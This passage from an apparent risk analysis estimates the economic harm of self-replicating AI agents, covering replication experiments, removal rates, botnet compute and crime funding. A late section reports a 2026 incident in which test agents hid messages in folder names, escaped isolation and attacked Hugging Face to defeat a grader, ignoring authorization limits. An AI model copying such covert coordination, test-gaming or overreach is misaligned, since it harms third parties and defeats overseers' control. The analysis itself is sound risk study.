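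Set against the terms of the model, the experiments look like this:

| Experiment | Success rate (q) | Time per attempt (τ) | Removal rate (μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | Separate skills only | Not estimated | Not measured |
| Air and colleagues | 0% to 33% for models copying themselves | Just under an hour in one chain | Not measured |
| Guan and colleagues | About 32% | No clear estimate for a real network | Not measured |
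| Zhou and Freeman | High, with the break-in made trivial | 28 to 150 hours, estimated for TV boxes | Not measured |

Each success in Palisade's experiment added one copy, so κ was 1. Outside the experiment, the number of copies added per success would depend on the computing power available.

### The removal rate nobody has measured

The last column of the table is the same in every row because nobody tried to remove the copies in any of the experiments. For safety reasons, Guan and colleagues even left out features that would have made their worm harder to find or delete. Without removal, any population with a success rate above zero would grow until it ran out of targets. Sceptics and pessimists disagree mostly about the removal rate, which was zero in these experiments.

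The closest evidence comes from the cleanup of Mirai. According to figures that La Nouvelle Tribune reports and Anthropic cites, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days when internet providers quarantined infected customers, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers. If infections disappeared at a constant rate, about 17% of the remaining infections disappeared each day with quarantine and about 9% without notification.

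The model uses the share of copies that disappear during one attempt, so the same daily removal rate hinders a slow replicator much more than a fast one. The next table uses the two Mirai rates and the attempt times from the experiments to show what share of attempts would have to succeed for the population to grow, if each success added one copy.

| Time per attempt | Success rate needed at 9% removal a day | Success rate needed at 17% removal a day |
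|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 28 hours | 11% | 19% |
| 71 hours | 25% | 41% |
| 150 hours | 45% | 68% |

Ordinary clean-up by internet providers might be enough to stop a replicator on TV boxes from spreading. The same clean-up would make almost no difference to a replicator that needed only an hour per attempt. If a third of its attempts succeeded, defenders would have to remove a third of its copies every hour to stop the growth. Making attempts fail, or relying on the shortage of suitable servers, would be more realistic.

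A copy spread over several devices is more fragile than these figures suggest. Anthropic's 26-billion-parameter model needed all 15 boxes because each held a different part of it. If each box had a 9% chance of being cleaned on a given day, the model would lose at least one box on about three days out of four. It would have to keep spares or replace the missing part quickly, and both would take computing power and time.

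However, the comparison with Mirai could understate or overstate how well AI replicators would spread. An AI replicator might survive a restart, which Mirai did not. The Toronto worm was also designed so that surviving agents could retake cleaned machines. But a model's weights are far larger than Mirai's program, so copying them is easier to notice. Still, Air and colleagues report that in some of Palisade's runs, the agent chose to download the weights from Hugging Face. A large download from a popular site may look unremarkable on a server used for AI work.

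A constant removal rate is also a simplification, because people tend to remove copies in bursts. An AI company might cancel a batch of stolen keys at once, or a software maker might release a patch that fixes the vulnerability most copies exploit. Suppose a population doubles every week between purges, and a purge once a month removes 90% of the copies. The population would grow almost twentyfold in the 30 days before each purge, so each purge would leave about twice as many copies as the previous one did. A monthly purge would have to remove about 95% of the copies to stop the population from growing over time.

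## How much computing power and money the copies could obtain

A growing population of copies eventually runs short of chips or the money to rent them. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, this shortage would lower κ, the number of copies that each success adds. The resource ceiling is the largest population that the available computing power and money can keep running.

A population would normally level off below that ceiling, because people would still be removing copies. Suppose κ starts at 1 and falls in proportion to the share of capacity already in use. If 30% of attempts succeed and 20% of copies disappear in the time an attempt takes, growth stops once a third of the capacity is in use. If there were room for 60,000 copies, the population would level off at about 20,000.

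The limit on how much computing power the copies could obtain is very low if they hijack household devices, higher if they rent chips, and highest if they steal chips in data centres.

### What a botnet of TV boxes could run

Kimwolf, the botnet of cheap Android devices, shows how many household machines one piece of malware can capture. According to the report *Kimwolf Exposed*, the Chinese security research team XLab took over one of the internet domains the operators used to control the botnet. On 4 December 2025, about 1.83 million internet addresses contacted that domain. A household's internet address can change, so a device could be counted more than once, but the count also missed many devices that were switched off or used other domains. XLab conservatively estimated that the botnet had more than 1.8 million devices.

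In Anthropic's test, 15 TV boxes working together produced 0.39 tokens a second. Kimwolf's 1.8 million devices would make 120,000 such groups, so their daily output would be

(1,800,000 ÷ 15) × 0.39 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 4 billion tokens

That is about 47,000 tokens a second. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, which is probably high for a model this small, anyone could buy the same output for about $4,000 a day.

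Anthropic's estimate is similar. Tom's Hardware reports that the company equated a botnet of about two million such devices with roughly 40 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. Renting 40 of these chips at $2 an hour each would cost $1,920 a day. Both figures overstate what the botnet could do, because the boxes in the test had more memory than many cheap models and shared a fast local network. Boxes in thousands of different homes would have to pass data over the internet.

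Counting copies would be misleading here. If the model that the 120,000 groups ran could replicate, they would count as 120,000 copies, but on Anthropic's figures each copy would produce in a day what one H100 produces in under half a minute.

Copies could obtain much more computing power by running on better machines. *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon* (Findley, 2026) describes running the same 26-billion-parameter model on an old storage server that cost less than $300 and has no graphics chip. The server produced about 5.2 tokens a second, the same as 200 of the TV boxes combined, so about 9,000 such servers could match all of Kimwolf. If set-up time depends mainly on how fast the model writes, the 71 to 150 hours that Anthropic estimated for this model on TV boxes would fall to between 5 and 11. A replicator that got into neglected office servers would therefore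 grow faster than one on TV boxes, and ordinary clean-up would do less to stop it.

All of this limits how much planning and problem-solving the copies could do, but not how much harm they could cause. A TV box that is nearly useless for running AI can still send junk traffic to a website. XLab estimates that Kimwolf could send close to 30 terabits a second. That is about 17 megabits a second from each device, a normal upload speed for a home connection. The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026) reports that Kimwolf and a related botnet, Aisuru, reached a record 31.4 terabits a second in an attack that lasted 35 seconds.

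Directing such attacks takes very little AI output. If choosing a target and sending the command took 10,000 tokens, the botnet could direct about 400,000 attacks a day. Kimwolf's human operators directed theirs without any AI on the devices. Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026) quotes the US Justice Department as saying that Kimwolf's attacks cost some victims more than $1 million each.

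Kimwolf's operators used its devices mainly to relay traffic for paying customers, and only secondarily to flood targets with traffic. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the customers included criminals who were faking clicks on advertisements or trying to break into accounts. A replicator whose botnet was too weak to run many useful copies might still sell access to it and spend the income on better chips elsewhere.

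The supply of vulnerable devices is limited, though, and other criminals want them too. According to Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026), several newer botnets copied Kimwolf's way of spreading and competed for the same devices. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted four botnets, including Kimwolf, that had infected more than three million devices between them. A replicator would have to take devices from such rivals or share devices with them.

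### What the copies could afford to rent

Copies with money can rent good chips. If they have to pay their own way, the limit is

largest self-funded population = yearly income ÷ yearly cost of running one copy

If one data-centre chip costs $2 an hour, an assumed round price, a copy that needs one chip costs $48 a day, or $17,520 a year. An income of $1 billion a year would then support about 57,000 copies. At $1 an hour, the same income would support about 114,000.

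One chip per copy is a reasonable assumption for a small model. The 27-billion-parameter model that Air and colleagues tested replicated itself using a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. Larger models need more chips. GLM-5.2, the model that completed Anthropic's replication test, takes up over a terabyte, so each copy would need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the same $1 billion would support only about 4,400 copies. However, several copies of a small model could share a chip, since an agent spends much of its time waiting for websites and programs to respond.

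Existing cybercrime gives a rough scale for how much the copies could earn. The FBI received a little over a million complaints for 2025, with reported losses of about $20.9 billion, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026). The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found about $820 million in ransomware payments that year and expected the figure to reach $900 million as it identified more of them. Chainalysis also put cryptocurrency theft at more than $3.4 billion, with North Korea taking about 59% (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto*).

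| Criminal income in 2025 | Amount | Chips it would rent for a year at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware payments | $820 million | 47,000 |
| A tenth of the losses reported to the FBI | $2.1 billion | 119,000 |
| Stolen cryptocurrency | $3.4 billion | 194,000 |
| All losses reported to the FBI | $20.9 billion | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. A replicator that earned as much as every ransomware gang in the world combined could rent fewer than 50,000 chips, which makes millions of self-funded copies seem unlikely.

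Criminals also don't keep everything their victims lose. Security Point Break (2026) reports that an FBI team handled cases involving $1.16 billion of attempted theft in 2025 and froze $679 million of it. More attacks don't bring in proportionally more money, either. The number of attacks that ransomware gangs claimed rose by half in 2025, but total payments stayed roughly level because the share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28%. Copies that extorted the same kinds of company would meet the same reluctance to pay, and would compete with each other for victims.

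The FBI's total understates all internet crime because it covers mostly American victims and only those who complain. For example, victims reported just $32.3 million of ransomware losses to the FBI, about 4% of the payments that Chainalysis traced worldwide. Still, the worldwide total for internet crime would have to be several times the FBI's for millions of copies to look affordable.

If each copy caused $100 of direct losses a day, it would take 5.5 million copies to cause $200 billion of losses in a year. Renting a chip for each copy would cost $96 billion a year, more than four times all the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Copies are therefore unlikely to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses through theft unless running them becomes far cheaper or somebody else pays for the chips.

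### A floor on losses

The same arithmetic gives a minimum for the damage. If copies pay for their computing power with stolen money, their victims must lose at least as much as the copies spend:

victims' losses ≥ number of copies × running cost per copy

If 10,000 copies each rented one chip for a year, they would cost their victims at least $175 million. This exceeds the Department of Homeland Security's $100 million threshold, although each copy would take less than $50 a day.

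The damage could exceed this figure. Copies might steal more than they spend, losing some of the money to frozen accounts and laundering costs. Victims also lose working time and other things that thieves don't gain, and in the Bashe ransomware scenario those losses were much larger than the ransoms.

The same inequality limits how many copies crime could support. If all the crimes that copies committed in a year cost victims less than $100 million, those crimes could have paid for no more than about 5,700 copies on rented chips. If investigators could tell which crimes the copies had committed, they could use victims' losses to set a rough upper limit on a population they couldn't count directly.

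The floor doesn't apply to honest income, because a customer who pays an agent for a usable website has lost nothing. For stolen money, it applies to the victims' losses rather than society's, since most of the money goes to the cloud company as rent. When copies run on stolen chips, the owner loses electricity and capacity. That loss may be close to the rental price on a busy server, but little more than the electricity bill on an idle one.

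### Whether agents earn enough to run themselves

An agent that wants to live by honest work has to pass a simple test. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write it as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The left side is the agent's expected revenue over some period. The costs on the right are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed work.

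Suppose an agent takes on freelance jobs that pay $500 and completes 2.5% of them well enough to be paid. It earns an average of $12.50 per attempt, so on a chip that costs $2 an hour, it loses money if an attempt takes more than about six hours. If it completes 25% of the jobs, it breaks even at about 62 hours per attempt. Qu and colleagues cite the 2.5% figure as a leading agent's success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a test of complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture and 3D modelling. That result is from 2025, and newer agents are much more capable, so today's rate is probably much higher.

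They also cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $1.19 for every hour of the week. That would just cover a model that costs about $1 an hour to run, which Qu and colleagues give as a reported price for one recent system, but not a chip at $2 an hour. Each copy would earn less if thousands tried the same thing, because the number of readers and advertisers wouldn't grow with the number of posts. A large population's income would therefore depend more on the size of the whole market than on what the first agent earned.

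Fraud pays far better when it works. The average complaint to the FBI in 2025 involved a loss of about $20,700, enough to rent a $2-an-hour chip for 14 months. A few very large losses pull that average up, but even $575, the median in the older complaints that Florêncio and Herley analysed, would pay for 12 days. A copy that committed one fraud of that size every 12 days and kept the proceeds would earn enough to keep running.

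Agents may find it harder to keep money and servers than to obtain them. They have no legal identity, so they struggle to open bank accounts. Qu and colleagues point out that agents could instead use cryptocurrency wallets, which work without identity checks, and that some AI services and cloud companies accept cryptocurrency. But even an agent with plenty of money stops running if the company hosting it closes its only account. The 2025 models that Black and colleagues tested were good at obtaining computing power but poor at keeping it.

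Qu and colleagues think self-funding agents are possible in the near term, but concede that evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods is limited. Few tests measure both what an agent earns and what it spends. Today's agents could probably cover the cost of running a small model for a while under good conditions. It is unknown whether they could do so for months while platforms banned their accounts and other copies competed for the same work.

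*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) simulates what happens to programs much simpler than AI replicators when their income stops. The programs share videos, hold their own Bitcoin and follow fixed rules about when to buy another server and install themselves on it. The simulation ran the real software against replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server rental company. Each server cost €3.27 a day.

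In one run, the first server started with €10,000 and had no income. The population grew to 33 servers within 25 days, then stopped growing, and the last server expired on day 153. The money could pay for about 3,060 server-days, regardless of how many servers shared it. AI copies funded by a single theft would face the same kind of limit. At $48 a day, $1 million buys about 20,800 copy-days, enough to run 1,000 copies for three weeks or 100 copies for seven months. An outbreak that grew quickly on a lump sum could therefore be close to running out of money when it looked most alarming.

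In a second run, the servers had an income, which Dogariu and Pouwelse paused whenever the number of running servers reached 60 and resumed once it fell to 40. The population lasted the full 510 days, mostly with between 40 and 80 servers. But the researchers had set the income at ten times the rent, partly because their simulated network lost about half of all payments. The run shows that the replication software works when money is plentiful, and the researchers don't claim that real users would pay that much.

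Most of the servers lasted less than about 80 days, and the population survived because a few rich ones kept replacing them. Servers that kept smaller reserves reproduced about 50% faster while money was coming in, and those with larger reserves survived no better when it stopped, although longer interruptions might have favoured them. In this run, freezing the accounts of typical servers would have achieved less than finding the few that held most of the money.

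### Stolen data-centre chips

Copies that broke into data centres could use chips far more powerful than those in household devices, without paying to rent them. Anthropic estimates that five servers with eight H100s each could do as much AI work as a botnet of two million TV boxes. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic thinks AI botnets might break into data centres to speed up their growth, although its experiments did not demonstrate this. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes the researchers as unsure what form replication would take. It might be a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a skilled hacking model that quickly breaches data centres, or a model that scams people out of computing credits.

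Cryptojackers mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines without permission. Because the owner pays for the electricity, the thief can profit even when the coins are worth less than the power used to mine them, in which case the victim loses more than the thief gains. A copy on a stolen chip would not pay for its electricity either, so it could survive without earning anything. The formula for self-funded populations would not apply to such copies, because their number would depend on how many chips they could reach and how long they could keep them.

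It is harder to use someone's AI chips unnoticed than to use the spare capacity of an ordinary computer. At $2 per chip per hour, a server with eight chips could earn $384 a day in rent, so its owner has good reason to check how it is being used. Universities and companies that bought servers for occasional projects may check less often.

Copies that used stolen keys to commercial AI services would not need their own chips. Access to a company's model is the main cost for the kind of agent that *Personality self-replicators* describes. If such an agent used $10 of the service a day, a stolen key with a spending limit of $5,000 a month would support about 16 of them. The copies would also get a far better model than they could run on most stolen hardware, but they would have to keep replacing keys as companies blocked them.

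The copies could obtain no more computing power than the world's stock of AI chips provides. Suppose that stock is equivalent to 20 million H100s. At $2 an hour each, renting them all would cost about $350 billion a year, so a replicator would have to hold every chip for about seven months to take $200 billion worth of computing. This would be obvious, because the AI services running on the chips would stop, and the businesses that depend on those services would lose far more than the rent. Taking 1% of the chips is easier to imagine. That would support 200,000 copies of a small model and cost the owners up to $3.5 billion a year, so any larger loss would have to come from what the copies did with the chips.

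## How much harm each copy would do

If 10,000 copies each occupied one data-centre chip for a year, the loss could be under $10 million or over $10 billion, depending on what they did. The figures in the table are invented, except the one for sabotage, which is the total loss from NotPetya.

| What 10,000 copies do for a year | Loss | What the loss depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Only keep themselves running | $9 million to $175 million | Whether the owners were using the chips |
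| Steal and defraud | $175 million to $365 million | How much each copy takes per day |
| Extort | About $1.9 billion | How long victims stop working |
| Break something by accident | Nothing to several billion dollars | How many organisations rely on what breaks |
| Sabotage | $10 billion or more | Which targets they choose |

The lowest figure is for electricity alone. A chip that draws a kilowatt, including cooling, costs its owner $2.40 a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The $175 million in the first two rows is a year's rent for 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each. The upper figure for theft assumes that each copy steals $100 a day.

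In the extortion case, the copies collect $175 million in ransoms, and each dollar of ransom comes with ten dollars in losses from stopped work and clean-up. That ratio is fairly modest compared with the mildest version of the Bashe ransomware scenario, in which the other losses were more than eighty times the ransoms.

The first three losses grow roughly in proportion to the number of copies, but the last two may not. Suppose 9,999 copies each steal the $48 a day it costs to rent a chip, and one more copy carries out a single attack that causes $2.5 billion in losses. That attack accounts for 93% of the year's losses. The average loss per copy is about $270,000, which is far more than each of the 9,999 copies causes and far less than the attacker does.

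### What the copies want and what they need

A population that aims only to survive has little reason to do more than cover its costs, so losses would stay near the small figures at the top of the table. A population that aims to grow needs more money, and ransoms bring in far more per victim than petty theft. If the copies are still pursuing a task that a person gave them, the harm is a by-product and could be almost anything. Losses would probably be highest if somebody had told the copies to do damage, since they would have no reason to stay hidden or to leave their victims solvent.

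The copies need power, networks and payment systems, so they have a reason to spare those services. This gives individual companies very little protection, because a copy that halts a car factory for a month still has electricity and its cloud account. Even an attack that hurts the whole economy might be worthwhile for the copy that carries it out, because that copy keeps the ransom while all the others share the consequences. Dependence on the economy therefore makes trillion-dollar losses less likely but does little to prevent losses in the billions.

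### A TV box and a car maker

The harm from a single intrusion varies widely. If running a small model adds three watts to a TV box's power use, its owner pays about $4 more for electricity over a year. A device that only hosts part of a model costs somebody a few dollars or less. Devices can do more harm when they are used to attack other people. In the attack on Dyn, Mirai's devices cost Sony about $25 for each address involved.

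The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover, a British car maker, is at the other extreme. According to the BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts*, the attack began in late August and stopped the company's manufacturing worldwide. The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* reports that the British factories stopped production for five weeks from 1 September and that nobody expected a full recovery before January 2026.

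The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the attack most likely cost the UK £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. That is about $2.5 billion, the amount 68,000 copies would take in a year if each took $100 a day.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*, the centre's analysts estimate an attack's cost using six measures, including the victim's interrupted business, the immediate response, the rebuilding of computer systems and supply chain interruptions. They combine this cost with an estimate of how many people the attack affected to place it on a five-point scale, and they rated the Jaguar Land Rover attack three.

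The estimate leaves out any ransom, according to ITPro, and the true cost could be higher if the attack seriously affected the systems that control factory machinery. It also covers only the UK, and the analysts made it while the disruption was still going on, so it is partly a forecast.

More than half of the £1.9 billion loss fell on Jaguar Land Rover itself. The rest fell on about 5,000 suppliers and on local businesses, an average of less than £190,000 per supplier. By contrast, the customers of NotPetya's best-documented victims lost four times as much as the victims did. The Federal Reserve study of NotPetya found no significant losses among the victims' suppliers, but a parts maker that sells mainly to one car company has nobody else to sell to when the production line stops. It would be unwise to apply a fixed multiplier to direct losses, because the two results differ so much and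 the Jaguar Land Rover figure is partly a forecast, while the NotPetya figure was estimated from companies' accounts.

The attack on Jaguar Land Rover is also an extreme case, the costliest cyberattack in British history. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR & Production Resilience* estimates that earlier attacks on two large British retailers, Marks & Spencer and Co-op, cost £270 million to £440 million combined. Most intrusions cost far less. But human criminals carried out all three attacks, so a replicator would not need unprecedented abilities to cost one company hundreds of millions of pounds. A few such attacks a year would do more damage than all the thefts by thousands of other copies.

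### What criminals earn and what crime costs

The best-known work on the gap between what criminals earn and the harm they do comes from Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2012), whose *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* began with a request from the UK Ministry of Defence after people had accused earlier studies of exaggerating. They separate four quantities:

- criminal income, the gross receipts of the crime;
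- direct loss, which victims suffer, including the stolen money and the time they spend sorting things out;
- indirect loss, which falls on society more widely, for instance when people avoid online banking because they fear fraud;
- defence spending, on things like antivirus software, fraud detection and the police.

The cost to society is the sum of the last three. Criminal income stays out of the sum because direct loss already contains it.

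The ratios between these quantities depend on the type of crime. Anderson and colleagues found that indirect losses and defence spending together roughly equalled what criminals earned from older frauds that the internet has transformed, such as payment card fraud, but could be about ten times what they earned from crimes that exist only because of the internet. For example, the botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. If the rest of the spam was equally profitable, all spammers together earned about $8 million, less than a hundredth of that spending.

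Anderson and colleagues repeated the study in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and got similar results, although about half of all property crime had by then moved online. Payment frauds and similar crimes cost a typical citizen tens of dollars a year, and the newer computer crimes cost tens of cents. Defending against the botnets and other infrastructure behind both kinds cost tens of dollars.

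If 10,000 copies each stole enough to rent a chip, they would take $175 million in total. By these ratios, that would cost society about $350 million if they used card fraud and more than $1.9 billion if they used the newer kinds of crime. The second figure is probably too high for a modest outbreak, because the ratios are averages. Companies already pay for spam filters and antivirus software, and a few thousand more thieves would not make them buy everything again. The estimate would be more realistic if the copies' methods made existing defences useless.

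### The attack on Hugging Face

In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, AI agents did very capable work, and the known losses were small. OpenAI's technical report describes a test called ExploitGym, whose 898 tasks each require an agent to break into a program through a particular flaw. OpenAI ran the test on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure their full hacking ability. The tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible.

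Agents with hopeless tasks looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work in isolation, but they could all fetch software from an internal store called Artifactory. Some discovered that they could leave each other messages there in folder names. They also found flaws in Artifactory that let them reach the internet. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in these messages.

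OpenAI and Hugging Face both describe the attack as a search for the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a somewhat different motive. METR's investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, found that the agents had already worked out how to generate correct answers. But the agents expected an automated grader to read the record of their work and reject any answer reached by cheating, so they attacked to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, without attacking anyone.

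OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

The attack moved quickly. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access keys in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers expose their own passwords and keys. Less than 12 hours later, another agent was running its own commands on one of those servers. Within another 13 hours, the agents had administrator-level control in several clusters, or groups of servers.

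By 13 July the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also held credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, databases and internal messaging. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. According to that reconstruction, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which appeared to be connected with the tests.

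Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face credits AI-assisted monitoring with spotting the intrusion. It locked the agents out on 13 July, a little over two days after its servers first leaked their keys. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet on 8 July, but the alert that led the company to discover them came on 19 July and concerned other agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it publicly.

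OpenAI had missed earlier chances. On 27 June, a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity from the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents sent Artifactory so much traffic that it went down. Responders then found that agents had taken administrator control of it, but the tests resumed on 7 July after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The outage is also a small example of accidental disruption, since the agents were relying on Artifactory to communicate.

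Most of the documented harm is the cost of responding. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or software, but it had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products, but it had to rebuild a cluster and shut down the research model, and it later paused training and added monitoring. Neither company said how much its clean-up cost. METR used about $400,000 worth of AI services, which OpenAI provided free, just to analyse what the agents had done.

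### Goal, defences or luck

The losses were probably small mainly because of the agents' goal. The agents had enough access to delete data or hold it for ransom, but they didn't need to do either to get what they wanted. METR had AI analysts classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 wanted credentials or infrastructure more broadly. They did not list money or destruction among the motives.

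One agent noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", but METR found that such reservations very rarely limited what agents did. With a different goal, such as raising money to keep running, the same models might therefore have done much more economic damage.

The intrusion at Hugging Face ended in two days partly because of the company's defences, but the attack had largely died down by then. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, and all 11 of the most important coordinators had stopped by early that morning. METR doesn't know why, though it suspects that some outside process shut them down. These agents depended on OpenAI's hardware and could disappear when their test runs ended, a limit that replicators with their own chips would not face.

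Luck also limited the damage. The agents relayed commands and stolen information through datasets that were public at the time, where a criminal could have found working credentials. Inside OpenAI, they replaced a trusted piece of software in Artifactory's cache with a version they controlled. Any other system that ran it could have been compromised too, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

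The incident is also a reason to doubt that copies would always protect themselves. METR found agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances because the results might help the others. One reasoned that it already had almost no chance and called the sacrifice rational. These agents were cheating on a test rather than trying to survive, and METR warns that it relied heavily on AI analysts that made mistakes. Still, if some copies would accept being shut down for a shared aim, the argument that a replicator won't damage what it needs is weaker.

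Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot. That seems a fair judgement of what the agents could do, but one low-cost incident is very weak evidence of what the next will cost. If one intrusion in a hundred cost $2.5 billion and the rest cost almost nothing, the average would be $25 million, but a single incident would look harmless 99% of the time.

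### Crimes that people would have committed anyway

Some of the damage copies did would replace damage by human criminals. The loss they add is

added loss = loss the copies cause − human-caused loss that no longer happens

If copies stole $2 billion and a quarter of it would otherwise have gone to human fraudsters, total losses to victims would rise by only $1.5 billion. Counting the full $2 billion would overstate the increase by a third.

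Replicators are most likely to displace other criminals where criminals already compete for something scarce. Kimwolf's imitators fought over the same TV boxes, so a replicator that captured a million of them would leave fewer for other botnets. Ransom money may be limited too, since total payments barely changed in 2025 despite many more attacks. But extra attacks can add to the losses even when criminals as a group earn no more, because a company that refuses to pay still has to rebuild its computers.

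Human criminals might also respond by moving to other victims or renting access from the replicators. Criminals have ignored some small businesses because attacking them took too long. Cheap AI attacks on those businesses would displace little existing crime, so almost all the damage would be additional.

Copies also can't displace more crime than humans commit. Victims reported $20.9 billion of losses to the FBI for 2025. Even if copies replaced all the crime behind those losses, an outbreak that cost $200 billion would still add about $179 billion. Subtracting displaced crime could remove much of an estimate of a few billion dollars, but it makes little difference to the largest estimates.

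## What containing the copies would cost

Defenders can easily spend more on an outbreak than the copies take from their victims, because many organisations that lose nothing still pay for extra checks. If nobody can tell whether the last copies are gone, those organisations may keep paying long after the thefts stop. Response costs therefore depend heavily on how long the copies persist, or on how long people believe some may still be running.

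### Conficker's long afterlife

Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, is the best-documented case of a clean-up that was never completed. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw a month earlier, but about a third of machines still lacked it in January 2009, and the worm infected millions. Each day, every infected computer tried to contact a new list of 250 internet domains. Its creators could send new instructions to the whole botnet by registering any one of them, so defenders had to block all 250 every day.

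The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes the coalition that did this. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the bodies that manage internet domains worked together without an official sponsor. The worm's creators then released a version that chose from 50,000 domains a day, and the coalition had less than three weeks to arrange blocking with more than 100 countries. It largely succeeded, though mistakes along the way let the creators update nearly a million machines.

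Blocking the domains cut the worm's authors off from the botnet but left the worm on the computers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) measured how quickly it disappeared, using the coalition's records. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year. At that rate, the number halves about every 18 months and takes ten years to fall by 99%. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the worm appeared.

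Conficker switched off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, which would otherwise have removed it. Two North American internet providers said some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after a clean-up. In many countries, infected machines disappeared more slowly than old versions of Windows did, so those still infected probably belonged to people who rarely upgraded anything. Asghari told CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* that the remaining victims "might remain infected forever". Several countries, including Germany and Japan, had national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster there.

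Providers may also have decided that cleaning up a disabled botnet wasn't worth the money. At the median rate of decline, an infected machine stays infected for about another two years on average. If it does $10 of harm a year, cleaning it now prevents about $21 of harm, which could be less than the cost of one support call. The provider pays for that call, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Ignoring these machines was still risky, because they were open to other malware too. About 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's records.

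Conficker's creators made little use of the botnet. In April 2009 it installed a fake antivirus program that cost $50 to $100, and police later arrested members of the $72 million fraud ring behind the program. That same month the Cyber Secure Institute, an American research group, estimated that Conficker had cost up to $9.1 billion, more than 120 times what the ring made. The institute extrapolated from studies of earlier attacks, so its figure is no more reliable than theirs. Manchester City Council in England estimated its own costs at about £1.5 million. About 4,000 losses of that size would add up to $9.1 billion. That many are conceivable for a worm that infected millions of machines, but nobody has shown that they occurred.

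### PHP2Shell and the price of precaution

In October 2026, organisations around the world shut down their websites because of an attack that had barely begun. Security researchers using an OpenAI model had found two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. An attacker who combined them could run commands on a web server without a password. The details leaked two days before the fix was due, so PHP's developers released it early, on 21 October. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that couldn't patch to consider taking their sites offline.

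Many organisations took websites or services offline after warnings about flaws in PHP. LBC's *Thirty-two Government services offline amid PHP cybersecurity issue* quotes a British minister as saying that the closures were largely precautionary. The National's *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (2026) reports that the BBC took down some web portals and Finland shut its government's public web services, while the Port of Rotterdam, many Dutch hospitals and several large Japanese companies also took sites or services offline. Australia's cyber security agency closed the site that carried its advice about the flaws.

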